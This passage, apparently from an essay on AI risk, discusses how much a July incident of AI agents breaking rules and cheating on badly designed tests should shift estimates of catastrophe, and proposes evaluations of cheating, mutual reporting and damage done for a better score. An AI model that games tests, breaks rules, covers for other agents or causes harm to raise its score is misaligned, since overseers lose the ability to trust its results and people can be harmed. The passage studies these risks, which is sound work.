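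How much the incident should change anyone else's mind depends on what they expected. Someone who thought AI agents would never break rules they understood has to revise that view. But a sceptic who already saw these systems as unreliable software that exploits badly designed tests might have given such an incident an 80 per cent chance, and a believer might have given it 90 per cent. The ratio between those figures is 1.125, which would raise an estimated 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to 22 per cent.

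Further tests can narrow some of the gap. Evaluators could give agents tasks that are possible and see whether the cheating stops, or offer them an easy way to report each other and count how many use it. They could also use a simulated company to find out how much damage an agent will do for a better score. But nobody can yet calculate the risk of the final steps, from a hacked company to human extinction, the way physicists in 1945 could calculate that their bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. So two people can agree on everything that happened in July and still give estimates of the chance of extinction that differ by a factor of a hundred.
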